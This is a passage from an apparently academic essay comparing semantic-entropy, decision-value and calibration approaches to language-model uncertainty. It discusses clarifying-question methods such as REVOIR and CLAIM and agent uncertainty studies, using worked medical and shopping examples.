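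The order was reversed in active learning, where the system chooses which pictures a person should label next. The best-guess version needed the fewest labels there. It is above zero only if plausible versions of the classifier disagree about the most likely label, so no labels are used on pictures where they differ only in confidence. This resembles the decision view's objection about case 1, which is that the logarithmic version gives weight to information that would not change the choice.

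These results support matching the measure to the task, but the best measure for a task is not always obvious beforehand. For example, the logarithmic measure did best at detecting unfamiliar pictures, even though that task is not marked with a logarithmic score. Hofman and colleagues warn that this result could depend on which pictures count as unfamiliar.

### Similar text, different consequences

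The third view shows that semantic entropy is coherent. It equals the expected loss due to uncertainty in a well-defined decision problem, and no evidence raises it on average. But the theorem's condition is easy to satisfy. A measure that is zero for every belief satisfies it, and so does the number of possible meanings minus one. The second measure is the loss to someone who must prepare for every possible answer, because being unprepared is unacceptable, and who loses 1 for each answer beyond the first. McCabe and colleagues found that estimates of the number of possible meanings detected wrong answers better than estimates of the entropy did. Coherence gives no reason to prefer either measure, and it does not show that anyone who asks about chest pain has losses like those of a forecaster with a logarithmic score. Such a user's losses are finite, so entropy cannot match them exactly.

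Measures based on similarity come closer to what matters to the user, because they score the answer the user receives. Wang and Holmes explicitly assume that the similarity score is the user's utility. This assumption is doubtful when a small difference in the text has large consequences. For example, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are "take 50 mg" and 40% are "take 5 mg", and the text similarity of the pair is 0.95 out of 1. The Bayes risk is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the answers are instead two differently worded instructions to take 5 mg after breakfast, equally common and with a similarity of 0.3, the Bayes risk is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the harmless variation scores more than 17 times as high as the dangerous one.

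Clustering by meaning does better here. It assigns 0.97 bits of entropy to the two doses and zero to the two wordings. A language model acting as judge would probably notice the different doses as well. But semantic entropy would also be 0.97 bits for the same split between 50 mg and 51 mg, a difference that would not matter for most drugs.

The direction of an error also matters, but most similarity scores are symmetric, meaning the first answer is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. With two possible answers, a symmetric score always selects the more common one, however much they differ. For the two doses, that is 50 mg. But if a tenfold overdose has a loss of 100 and a tenfold underdose a loss of 5, the expected loss is 40 for taking 50 mg and 3 for taking 5 mg. In case 2, every symmetric score selects "muscle strain".

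Neither framework requires losses to be symmetric. Tomov and colleagues allow any measure of difference, so a developer could give "heart attack" a small loss when the truth is a strain and "muscle strain" a large loss when the truth is a heart attack. With the regrets of 3 and 97 from the hospital example, the system would answer "heart attack" in case 2, with a Bayes risk of 2.85. That answer conveys the right level of alarm, but it is a strange thing to tell someone who has a 95% chance of a muscle strain. The useful reply is "this is probably a strain, but go to hospital", and the system can choose it only if the developer includes advice among the possible actions and assigns it the user's losses. The system would then be doing the calculation that the decision view already recommends.

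## Can the system know the user's decision?

Every calculation on the decision view requires a table of losses, which the developer of a general-purpose assistant rarely has. In case 2 (95% muscle strain, 5% heart attack), two users may type the same message but have different losses. If the hospital trip has a loss of 3 for one user, that user should go, and a perfect diagnosis is worth 2.85. If the other is four hours away and the trip has a loss of 10, that user should stay home, and the diagnosis is worth 4.5.

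A loss table can also leave out the decision that matters. In case 1, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was zero because all four minor illnesses call for rest at home. But a user who is due to visit a newborn tomorrow must also decide whether to go. Postponing the visit has a loss of 3, and going has a loss of 20 if the illness is influenza and, for simplicity, 0 otherwise. At a 25% chance of influenza, the user should postpone, and a diagnosis would be worth 2.25. A system whose loss table covers only the choice between home and hospital would still compute an EVPI of zero and give no warning, whereas semantic entropy, at 2 bits, would trigger one.

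People also save answers, forward them to relatives, or let an agent store them and act on them weeks later, when the options have changed. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with software that predicts skin diseases. One company may sell the same model to many clinics with different treatments and losses, and a clinic's losses change when a new treatment arrives.

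### When one test is better for everybody

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two ways to compare sources of information. One can fix a decision and ask which source helps more with it, or look for an ordering that holds for every decision. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when sources can be ordered in the second way.

Of the two heart attack tests described earlier, one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Someone with the 90% test can imitate the other by reversing each result with probability 37.5%, so they can do anything that someone with the 60% test can do, whatever the decision. Statisticians call adding noise in this way garbling. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states Blackwell's theorem, that one source is at least as good as a second for all losses and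 all prior beliefs if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

The "if" half follows from the imitation argument. The "only if" half is harder to prove and matters more here, because it implies that when neither of two tests is a garbling of the other, each is better for someone.

Rauh and colleagues give such a pair, two tests with opposite errors, which fits case 2 well. A sensitive test is positive for every heart attack, but also for 10% of strains. A strict test is never positive for a strain, but misses 10% of heart attacks. Noise cannot turn the sensitive test into the strict one, because it would have to remove the false positives while keeping the true positives. It also cannot turn the strict test into the sensitive one, because the missed heart attacks give the same negative result as the strains.

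A user choosing between home and hospital could use these tests, and so could a doctor deciding whether to give a clot-dissolving drug that can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the doctor's loss is 30 for giving the drug to someone with a strain, 20 for withholding it from someone with a heart attack, and 0 otherwise. The doctor should then give the drug only if the probability of a heart attack exceeds 60%.

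| | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks with a positive result | 100% | 90% |
| Strains with a positive result | 10% | 0% |
| Value to the user choosing home or hospital | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| Value to the doctor deciding on the drug | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average fall in entropy (bits) | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The user, who is the patient, does better with the sensitive test because a negative result rules out a heart attack completely. That test has no value for the doctor, since even a positive result raises the probability only to 34%, and the doctor withholds the drug either way. Ranking the tests by entropy puts the strict test first, which is the better choice for the doctor but not for the patient.

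Any single score has this problem, because it ranks every pair of sources, and many pairs have no ranking that suits every user. Ranking by entropy agrees with Blackwell's ordering wherever that ordering exists, since garbling a source never increases the average reduction in entropy. For the remaining pairs, ranking by entropy favors some users over others, and so does ranking by decision value when the developer has guessed the table of losses.

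A source can remove more entropy than another under every possible prior belief and still be worse for some decisions. Rauh and colleagues construct two sources that show this. In their example, the source that removes more entropy leaves 0.91 bits of uncertainty on average and the other leaves 1.25, yet the first is worth 0.375 to the agent and the second 0.5. Much of what the first source reveals is about a state in which both actions yield zero utility.

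Knowing roughly what kind of decision users face can settle some of these cases. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes a second ordering, due to Lehmann, for decisions in which states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states. One example is matching the urgency of care to the severity of an illness. Lehmann's ordering ranks more pairs than Blackwell's, but it can't rank the two tests above because both the patient's decision and the doctor's have this form.

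### Asking, averaging and preparing for the worst

A supporter of the decision view can reply that the system should ask the user. Suppose everyone who sends the case 2 message has the same 5% risk, but nine in ten have a trip loss of 3 and one in ten has a trip loss of 10.

| Policy | Expected loss, nearby users | Expected loss, remote users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone to hospital | 3 | 10 | 3.7 |
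| Tell everyone to stay home | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask about the trip, then advise | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |

Asking lowers the average loss by 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the question adds a loss of less than 0.5. The system only has to find out whether the trip loss is above or below 5, not the user's full table of losses, and "How long would it take you to get to a hospital?" may be enough. Still, a person with chest pain may not want to answer questions, and many people can't say how they would weigh a wasted afternoon against a small risk of death. The system also can't tell from the answer what a relative will do with the advice next month.

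If the developer averages over users instead, the system sends everyone to hospital. Of the policies that treat all users alike, this one has the lowest average loss, but each remote user's expected loss is 5 points higher than necessary.

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) use averaging to grade systems that give an answer with an uncertainty score. In their setting, a user accepts or rejects the answer, and the cost of rejecting varies from user to user. An ideal user rejects whenever the answer's expected loss exceeds that cost. The grade is the average loss over all rejection costs $\gamma$, weighted in proportion to $\gamma^{\,n-1}$, and someone has to choose $n$.

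The choice of $n$ greatly affects the penalties for overconfident systems. For questions with very many possible answers, a wrong answer given with 95% confidence gets a penalty of 3.05 if $n=0$, and one given with 99.9% confidence gets 6.91. With $n=1$ the penalties are 1.90 and 2.00, so the extra overconfidence adds little. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. This advice is sensible, but a developer needs some idea of who the users are and what they could lose to follow it.

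Guarding against the worst case avoids the need for weights, but the result depends on which worst case the developer means. If it is the worst-off type of user, the system compares a loss of 10 for remote users sent to hospital with a loss of 5 for anyone told to stay home. It then tells everyone to stay home, although nine in ten should go to hospital. If it is the worst medical condition, staying home could lose 100, so the system sends everyone to hospital as long as it can't rule out a heart attack.

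Simeone describes an intermediate rule for an agent that doesn't trust its probabilities. The agent keeps a set of plausible distributions and picks the action that does best under the least favourable one. Changing the sampling temperature moved the model's probability of a heart attack between 0.3% and 19%. An agent that treated this whole range as plausible would plan for 19% and send even the remote users to hospital. Such rules protect against disaster, but a general assistant that followed them for every question would be tiresome to use.

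### Reporting probabilities and letting users decide

The most attractive reply is that the system should report calibrated probabilities and leave the losses to the user. If the system reports a 5% risk, the nearby user goes to hospital and the remote user stays home, and the developer doesn't have to guess anything about either of them. Simeone's proof that acting on calibrated probabilities is the best policy on average applies to both users. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with a second, "no surprises", which means that a user who trusts the probabilities suffers, on average, exactly the loss they expected, whatever their loss function.

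When there are only two possible states, ordinary calibration is enough. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that, in this case, it is equivalent to giving accurate loss estimates to every user who makes a yes-or-no decision using a threshold. Most questions have more than two possible answers, and for those a developer can check calibration in a way that leaves some users without accurate loss estimates.

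Suppose an assistant tells a group of users that they have a 95% chance of a strain, 4.9% of a bruised rib and 0.1% of a heart attack. In fact, 95% have a strain, 1% a bruised rib and 4% a heart attack. The assistant's figure for the leading answer is perfectly calibrated, and it would pass the check that Nakkiran and colleagues applied to language models. But a nearby user who trusts the other two figures expects a loss of 0.1 from staying home. The true expected loss is 4, so that user should have gone.

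The full remedy, called distribution calibration, requires every probability in a list to be right for the group of people who receive that list. With ten possible diagnoses and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible lists, and the developer needs enough patients with each list to check it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes (here, diagnoses).

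Their alternative is decision calibration, which limits the guarantee to a stated set of users. Let $\hat p$ be the prediction, $s$ the true state, $\hat s$ an imaginary state drawn from the predicted probabilities, and $\delta$ a rule that turns predictions into actions. The predictor is decision calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(\hat p),\hat s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(\hat p),s)\big]$$

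for every loss $\ell$ and every rule $\delta$ in the set. In words, each of these users can work out their true average loss from the predictions alone. Zhao and colleagues show that familiar kinds of calibration are special cases for particular users. Calibrating only the leading answer protects people who either accept that answer or say "I don't know" at a fixed cost. It does not protect anyone choosing between home and hospital.

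A developer can serve all users who have up to, for example, five options without knowing the options or the losses. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm adjusts an already trained predictor for all such users, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of options and classes. On images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. This largely answers the objection that nobody can list the users' decisions in advance.

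Zhao and colleagues' result is only a partial answer, partly because it concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A chatbot gets open-ended questions, and for most of them nobody records what turned out to be true. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their guarantee holds on average over a population, not for each individual decision. And some users need more information than the system reports. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) deals with systems that predict a quantity, such as a financial return. A calibrated average is enough for someone whose loss rises in proportion to the quantity, but a risk-averse investor also needs to know how likely a very bad year is. The usual fix is to predict additional features of the outcome, but for many kinds of loss the number of features needed becomes exponentially large.

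No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so users also need to know how much they could lose by trusting one. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents calibration decision loss, the most that any user could lose on average, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Losses in the hospital example run from 0 to 100, so with a calibration decision loss of 0.01, a user could lose up to 1 point per decision on average, a third of the loss from a needless trip.

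### Action entropy

To use action entropy, a developer needs to know only what a user can do and which action is best in each state. A developer may know both without knowing the losses. Any doctor can say that a heart attack calls for a hospital and a cold does not, but few would put a number on the loss from a wrong decision in either case.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, Niu and Zhang (2026) formalize uncertainty over decisions as pragmatic entropy. They group strings by meaning, group those meanings by which action is best, and compute the entropy of the final groups. Merging groups never raises entropy, so pragmatic entropy is at most the semantic entropy, which is at most the entropy over strings. In one of their examples, a self-driving car distinguishes a green light, a yellow light, a short red and a long red. The entropy is 1.99 bits over the four signals,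 1.54 over three meanings (green and yellow both mean "proceed with caution") and 0.99 over the two actions, go and stop.

In case 1, staying home is best for all four illnesses, so the action entropy is 0 bits and the false alarm disappears. In case 2, there is a 95% probability that staying home is best and a 5% probability that going to hospital is best, which gives 0.286 bits, the same as the semantic entropy. But the action entropy is also 0.286 bits for a person who heads for their favourite café knowing there is a 5% chance that it is shut and another would have been better. If the wrong café has a loss of 1, perfect information is worth 0.05 to this person and 2.85 to the one with chest pain. A threshold on action entropy would flag both decisions or neither. Niu and Zhang use utilities only to find the best action when they compute the entropy, and they define the value of information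 separately.

Another of their examples shows that the measure depends on the earlier grouping by meaning, because a cluster that is too coarse can hide a difference that should change the action. The light is green with a probability of 60%, yellow with 30% and red with 10%. Green and yellow again share a meaning, and Niu and Zhang report 0.469 bits both for the meanings and for the actions. By their own table of utilities, however, the car should stop at a yellow light, which scores +1 for stopping and −2 for going. Their theory requires splitting such a mixed meaning, which raises the action entropy to 0.971 bits, about twice the reported figure.

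Action entropy can also mean the entropy of the actions a model proposes, which can differ greatly from the entropy of the best action in hindsight. A model that reasons well about case 2 recommends the hospital every time, so its proposals have zero entropy even though the best action in hindsight is still uncertain. If a model wrongly tells every such user to stay home, its proposals also have zero entropy.

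### Evidence from agents

The second version is easy to measure for AI agents because they act by themselves, so the developer can see the options and record the choices. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each task in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a set of phone-style apps (AppWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Their program merges equivalent situations from different runs into one point on a graph and checks how often the runs led to the same action there. The expected agreement at each point is the chance that two independent runs lead to the same action, which equals one minus the Brier measure of uncertainty. The task's score is a weighted average of the expected agreement over all the points.

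This score had an average AUC of 0.811 for predicting whether the agent would succeed in at least half of its runs. Asking the agent how confident it was gave 0.769. Discrete semantic entropy over whole sequences of actions gave only 0.632, probably because it counts two runs as different if one contains a single extra step.

The level of detail used to describe an action affects the results, as it did for meanings. When Ma and colleagues compared only the names of commands and ignored their arguments, the average AUC fell from 0.811 to 0.794. Arguments matter in the household environment because "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps and reveals little without the destination. Leaving them out lowered the AUC for GPT-5.4-mini there from 0.907 to 0.807. With the apps, where the agents used around 200 different commands, names alone did slightly better than names with arguments.

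The results also include both errors one would expect from a measure that doesn't account for losses. In one household task, the agent successfully put a saltshaker on a cabinet in all ten runs. It started by looking around in five runs and by going straight to a countertop in the other five, so agreement between the runs was 0.44, although the choice made no difference to the outcome. In the online shop, the agents failed some tasks in all ten runs while behaving very consistently, and the AUCs were only 0.64 to 0.72. Ma and colleagues suggest that shopping follows such a fixed routine of searching, clicking and buying that even failed attempts look alike.

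In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at single steps. They took 2,411 steps by an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same simulated household, had GPT-5.2 mark each step as sensible or not, and tested 15 uncertainty measures on the model's choice of action. The table shows five of these measures.

| Measure, computed over the chosen action | AUC |
|---|---|
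| Mean token entropy | 0.710 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.545 |

Semantic entropy came sixth of the 15 measures, and the top three need no repeated sampling. This is weaker evidence against measuring uncertainty over meanings than it may seem, because the agent had to copy one command from a list, so there were no paraphrases for clustering to remove. It does suggest that grouping by meaning adds little once the actions are explicit. The top three measures did worse when Piatrashyn and colleagues applied them to the model's written reasoning instead of its action, with AUCs of 0.596 to 0.682.

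They then let the agent pass uncertain steps to a larger model. With perplexity as the signal and GPT-5.2 as the larger model, the agent completed 80.8% of tasks while passing on only about 15% of steps. It completed 77.0% when it passed on steps at random, and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3% when it took every step. They chose the threshold to give about five such calls per task, not according to how serious a mistake would be. The agent is therefore no more likely to seek help before an irreversible step than before a harmless one, such as reopening a cupboard, unless it is more uncertain about the irreversible step.

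### What people do with displayed uncertainty

Leaving the decision to the user works only if people respond sensibly to the uncertainty they see. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people in the United States who did not have medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of responses from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were right and four wrong. They could follow links in the responses or search the web before answering.

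A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole response, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
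| Score for each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram of steps made them check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The single score and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

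This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that displaying a percentage will solve the problem, but it isn't a fair test of calibrated probabilities. The scores came from the model's own statements and token probabilities, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them uncalibrated to match what current systems offer. Each display also used a different method to compute uncertainty, so the displays differed in more than their level of detail. One hopeful sign was that people shown the single score reported searching the web on 51% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 40% of those it got right.

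The participants had no patient to treat and would lose only the mark for a wrong answer. The study therefore can't show whether people check more when the stakes are higher, as they should under the decision view.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing fact is how much users' losses differ. In case 2, everyone with a trip loss below 5 should go to hospital. If a survey found that 99% of people who ask about chest pain have a trip loss below 5, a standard table of losses would work for nearly all of them, and the objection would be weak for chest pain questions. If only half did, the developer would need a system that asks users about their losses or reports probabilities. The survey could also record how often people later use an answer for a decision they didn't have in mind when they asked.

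A direct comparison would give participants the same questions and answers but randomly assign them different options and real payments for good decisions. Three groups would get warnings, based on semantic entropy for the first, a standard table of losses for the second, and losses the participants had stated themselves for the third. A fourth group would get calibrated probabilities with no warning. The experiment would compare the groups' average losses, including the time spent answering the system's questions. If semantic entropy beat the standard table across the range of losses that the survey found, the meaning view would be right about general assistants. If the standard table did nearly as well as the stated losses, developers could ignore most differences between users.

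## Does asking by decision value beat asking by entropy?

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask a question before it acts. On the decision view, it should pick the question whose answer would most improve its action on average, and ask nothing if the improvement is not worth the interruption. On the meaning view, it should pick the question that most reduces its uncertainty about what the user means, and stop when little is left. Both rules can run on the same model with the same candidate questions, so researchers can test this disagreement more directly than most.

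*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied the decision rule to StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people often leave out something a helper needs. In the paper's example, someone asks an Ubuntu forum for help with environment variables. A helper could ask which version of Ubuntu they have. Knowing the make of their wifi card would not help, and if the helper asked whether they have one particular build, a "no" would reveal very little.

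Their program scores a question $q$ about a post $p$ by averaging over the possible answers $a$:

$$\sum_a P(a\mid p,q)\,U(p+a)$$

Here $U(p+a)$ measures how complete the post would be with the answer added. Rao and Daumé call this score the EVPI, but it does not subtract the value of the post as it stands. That value is the same for every question, so omitting it doesn't affect how the questions rank, but it does mean the score can't show whether to ask anything at all.

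They trained the utility function on 77,097 sets of a post, a question and an answer, split between training and testing. A network learned to distinguish the question and answer that actually followed a post from nine other pairs taken from similar posts. It therefore gives high scores to questions that helpers tend to ask, whether or not the answers solved the problem. The program beat simpler models when ten technical experts judged questions for 500 posts. However, two experts looking at the same post rarely chose the same best question. Their agreement was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One expert's best question was usually acceptable to the other (0.87), so a post often has several good questions.

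The two rules' choices differ most when some missing facts matter more than others. Suppose an assistant is ordering lunch for a visitor. The visitor likes one of four drinks, each equally likely, and has a 2% chance of having a nut allergy. The wrong drink has a loss of 1. The best dish contains nuts and has a loss of 1,000 if the visitor is allergic, while a plain dish has a loss of 2 either way.

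| Question | Fall in entropy | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which drink do you like? | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| Do you have a nut allergy? | 0.14 bits | 1.96 |

If the assistant can ask only one question, information gain selects the drink and decision value selects the allergy.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, a program from September 2026, comes closest to a direct test of the two rules. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built it on ordinary language models, with no extra training. In the version for answering questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

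1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each of the five intents. The weighted average of the ratings is the expected reward for answering now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that answer in the same way. The average rating is the expected reward after asking.
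4. The program subtracts a cost for the words the user must read and write. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

The difference between the rewards in steps 3 and 2 estimates the expected value of sample information (EVSI), with the model simulating the user. A message has no penalty if it stays within a word budget, such as 100 words to read or 50 to write. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget.

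One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the 1947 film and 0.3 to the remake, and that the right name earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Answering "Gwenn" has an expected reward of 0.7, so asking which film the user means is worth 0.3, before any penalty for asking. If an answer that gives both names would earn 0.9 from either user, asking is worth only 0.1. The entropy over intents is 0.88 bits in both cases, because it does not depend on which answers are available.

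Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built two controls that use the same guesses and probabilities. The first, REIGN, replaces the reward with the negative entropy of the probabilities, so it picks questions by expected information gain minus the word penalties. The second keeps asking until the entropy falls below a tuned threshold. They prompt the model to merge any two guesses that the same answer would satisfy, so the entropy over guesses is close to an entropy over meaning clusters.

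### Results on ambiguous questions

The tests used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible intents each. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1 against a reference. When GPT-5.4-mini was the assistant and the user could not reply to its answer, both controls came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

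That ratio depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rescaled entropy to run from 0 to 1 so they could compare it with the penalty for words, and REIGN would stop sooner on a different scale. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of questions is fairer. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, allow this because they ran it with seven word budgets.

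| Average number of questions | REVOIR | REIGN |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 0.537 | 0.526 |
| About 4 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| About 5 | 0.550 | 0.540 |

REVOIR leads by about 0.01 in each row. Answering immediately scored 0.495. Asking two questions chosen by information gain raised the score by 0.031, and choosing them by decision value raised it by 0.042, about a third more. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking at all. The entropy threshold did worst of the methods that ask questions, scoring 0.522 after an average of 3.9 questions.

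A third method, ReAct, is a standard prompt that has the model reason before each step and decide whether to ask, without computing value or entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, almost the same as REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini it asked very few questions and its answers were less correct than REVOIR's.

REVOIR's advantage also depends on penalizing each question. Without a penalty, methods are compared by the highest score they reach with any number of questions, and REVOIR came second with 0.553. A version of ReAct that generates 20 candidates at each step reached 0.564, using more than three times as much computing. REVOIR scored highest once the penalty exceeded 0.008 per question, measured on the scale of correctness. That penalty is small, since most people would probably give up more than a hundredth of an answer's quality to avoid another question.

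The assistant can also cover several meanings in one reply. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering and asked nothing, it beat every method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The marking scheme did not penalize length, so long answers that covered every reading did well. Some users would prefer such a list to a question, but a list would be less suitable for an agent that has to book one flight or delete one file.

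### When the user can correct the assistant

In a second version of the test, a dissatisfied user can correct the answer and the assistant tries again, so answering also works as a way of asking. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now. Simulating whether each user would object takes a lot of computing, so the program estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading guess. Although REVOIR is built on the decision view, this estimate is the "best guess" measure of uncertainty from the third view, which doesn't account for stakes.

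With Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest word budget, REVOIR asked an average of 1.0 question in this version, down from 1.9 when its answer was final. At the other six budgets, its total number of questions and corrections also fell, for example from 5.6 to 3.9 at the largest. REIGN's total rose at every budget, and the entropy threshold's rose from 3.9 to 11.9. With a fixed threshold, the assistant has no reason to prefer an easy correction to a series of questions.

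In this version, where questions are free, REIGN, which asks by information gain, reached the highest score, 0.577 against REVOIR's best of 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections to REVOIR's 3.6. Its higher score fits Good's theorem, under which an ideal agent loses nothing by asking a free question, even a useless one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. These gains are larger than those in the question-answering test, but they do not show that asking by decision value beats asking by entropy, because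 the main comparison has no entropy-based control. Better guesses about users' preferences could explain the gains just as well.

### The same confidence at different stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) tested a similar calculation in four settings: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The agent estimates how much each question would improve its final choice, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. The main comparison method asks questions until the model's stated confidence in its best guess passes a threshold. Other methods ask a fixed number of questions or let the model decide when to stop. The value-based agent matched or beat the best tuned comparison method in 18 of 20 conditions.

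The effect of stakes is clearest in the animal and disease games, where a correct animal is worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. When Gemini 2.5 Flash asked by decision value, raising the penalty per question from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the average number of questions from 8.5 to 4.2 for animals, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 for diseases. With a 90% confidence threshold, it asked an average of 11.3 questions about animals and 9.3 about diseases, and these numbers would be the same whatever the penalty.

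In one pair of games that Dong and colleagues describe, the confidence rule stopped at 90% with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value agent continued for a few more questions and correctly settled on constipation. In the animal game, it stopped at 55% confidence after eight questions with the right animal, an alpaca, while the confidence rule went on to question 17 and gave the same answer. (They chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often this happens.)

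The paper's headline gain is "up to 1.36 utility points". In a different comparison, it reports a score of 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, a gap of 2.65. The score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before costs are subtracted.

| Model and cost per question | Value agent | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five fixed questions) | 1.36 |
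| GPT-4.1, 0.01 | 14.14 | 11.49 (90% confidence) | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (limit of 20 questions) | −0.26 |

The value agent's 2.65 lead is over confidence thresholds only. In that condition, a simple rule of asking up to 20 questions did slightly better than the value agent. The 1.36 lead is over the best rival of any kind, but it is less secure than it looks because a second set of results for the same model, game and cost gives a lead of only 0.26 (4.05 for the value agent and 3.79 for its best rival).

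The value agent lost to its best rival when the penalty for asking was high, by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10 and by 0.96 at a penalty of 0.20. At the higher penalty, the value agent scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help, like the user who overrated a medical test in the earlier example. Dong and colleagues found that the models were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

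These results are evidence against stopping at a fixed level of confidence, but they are less informative about using entropy to choose questions. In the diagnosis game, the model was prompted to write questions that would each roughly halve the set of possible conditions, so the value agent was choosing among questions already written to be informative.

### When the two rules agree

In some tasks, asking by decision value and asking by entropy differ little. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained an assistant to work out which item in a shop a customer meant. The reward was 1 for the right item, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. They rewarded the assistant for the outcome and not for reducing entropy, but over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still possible.

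With two equally likely items, guessing gives an average reward of 0, while asking one question that separates them leads to a reward of 0.9. Guessing does worse with more items. Asking therefore has a higher average reward than guessing exactly when the entropy is above zero, as long as a useful question is available.

In this task, every wrong item has the same loss, and no single action suits two different customers. A test of the two rules needs tasks where at least one of these conditions fails. CondAmbigQA meets this requirement to some extent, because one answer can partly satisfy several intents. But it has no questions where a mistake is a hundred times worse than in others, which may be why REVOIR's lead there is small.

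### The evidence for entropy

The best case for asking by entropy comes from open-ended requests, such as "Give me some gift ideas", where nobody has written down the losses. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) had five language models answer each request and computed the entropy over the meaning clusters. They treated a request as unclear if the entropy was at least 0.45 in natural logarithms. A split of four answers to one has an entropy of 0.50, so one answer that differs in meaning from the other four is enough for a request to count as unclear.

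The program then writes three questions and simulates a reply to each. The five models answer again using each reply, and the program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Because this takes up to 25 model calls per request, Yang and colleagues used the program to produce about 10,000 training examples for one 8-billion-parameter model. The trained model decides in a single call, and its results were similar to those of an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples.

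To see what information gain contributed, they trained another version on questions chosen without it. The table shows how often each version asked about the same missing detail as a reference question.

| Test set | Chosen by information gain | Chosen without it |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 55.17% | 43.05% |
| IN3 | 71.58% | 50.52% |
| CLAMBER | 62.27% | 44.97% |

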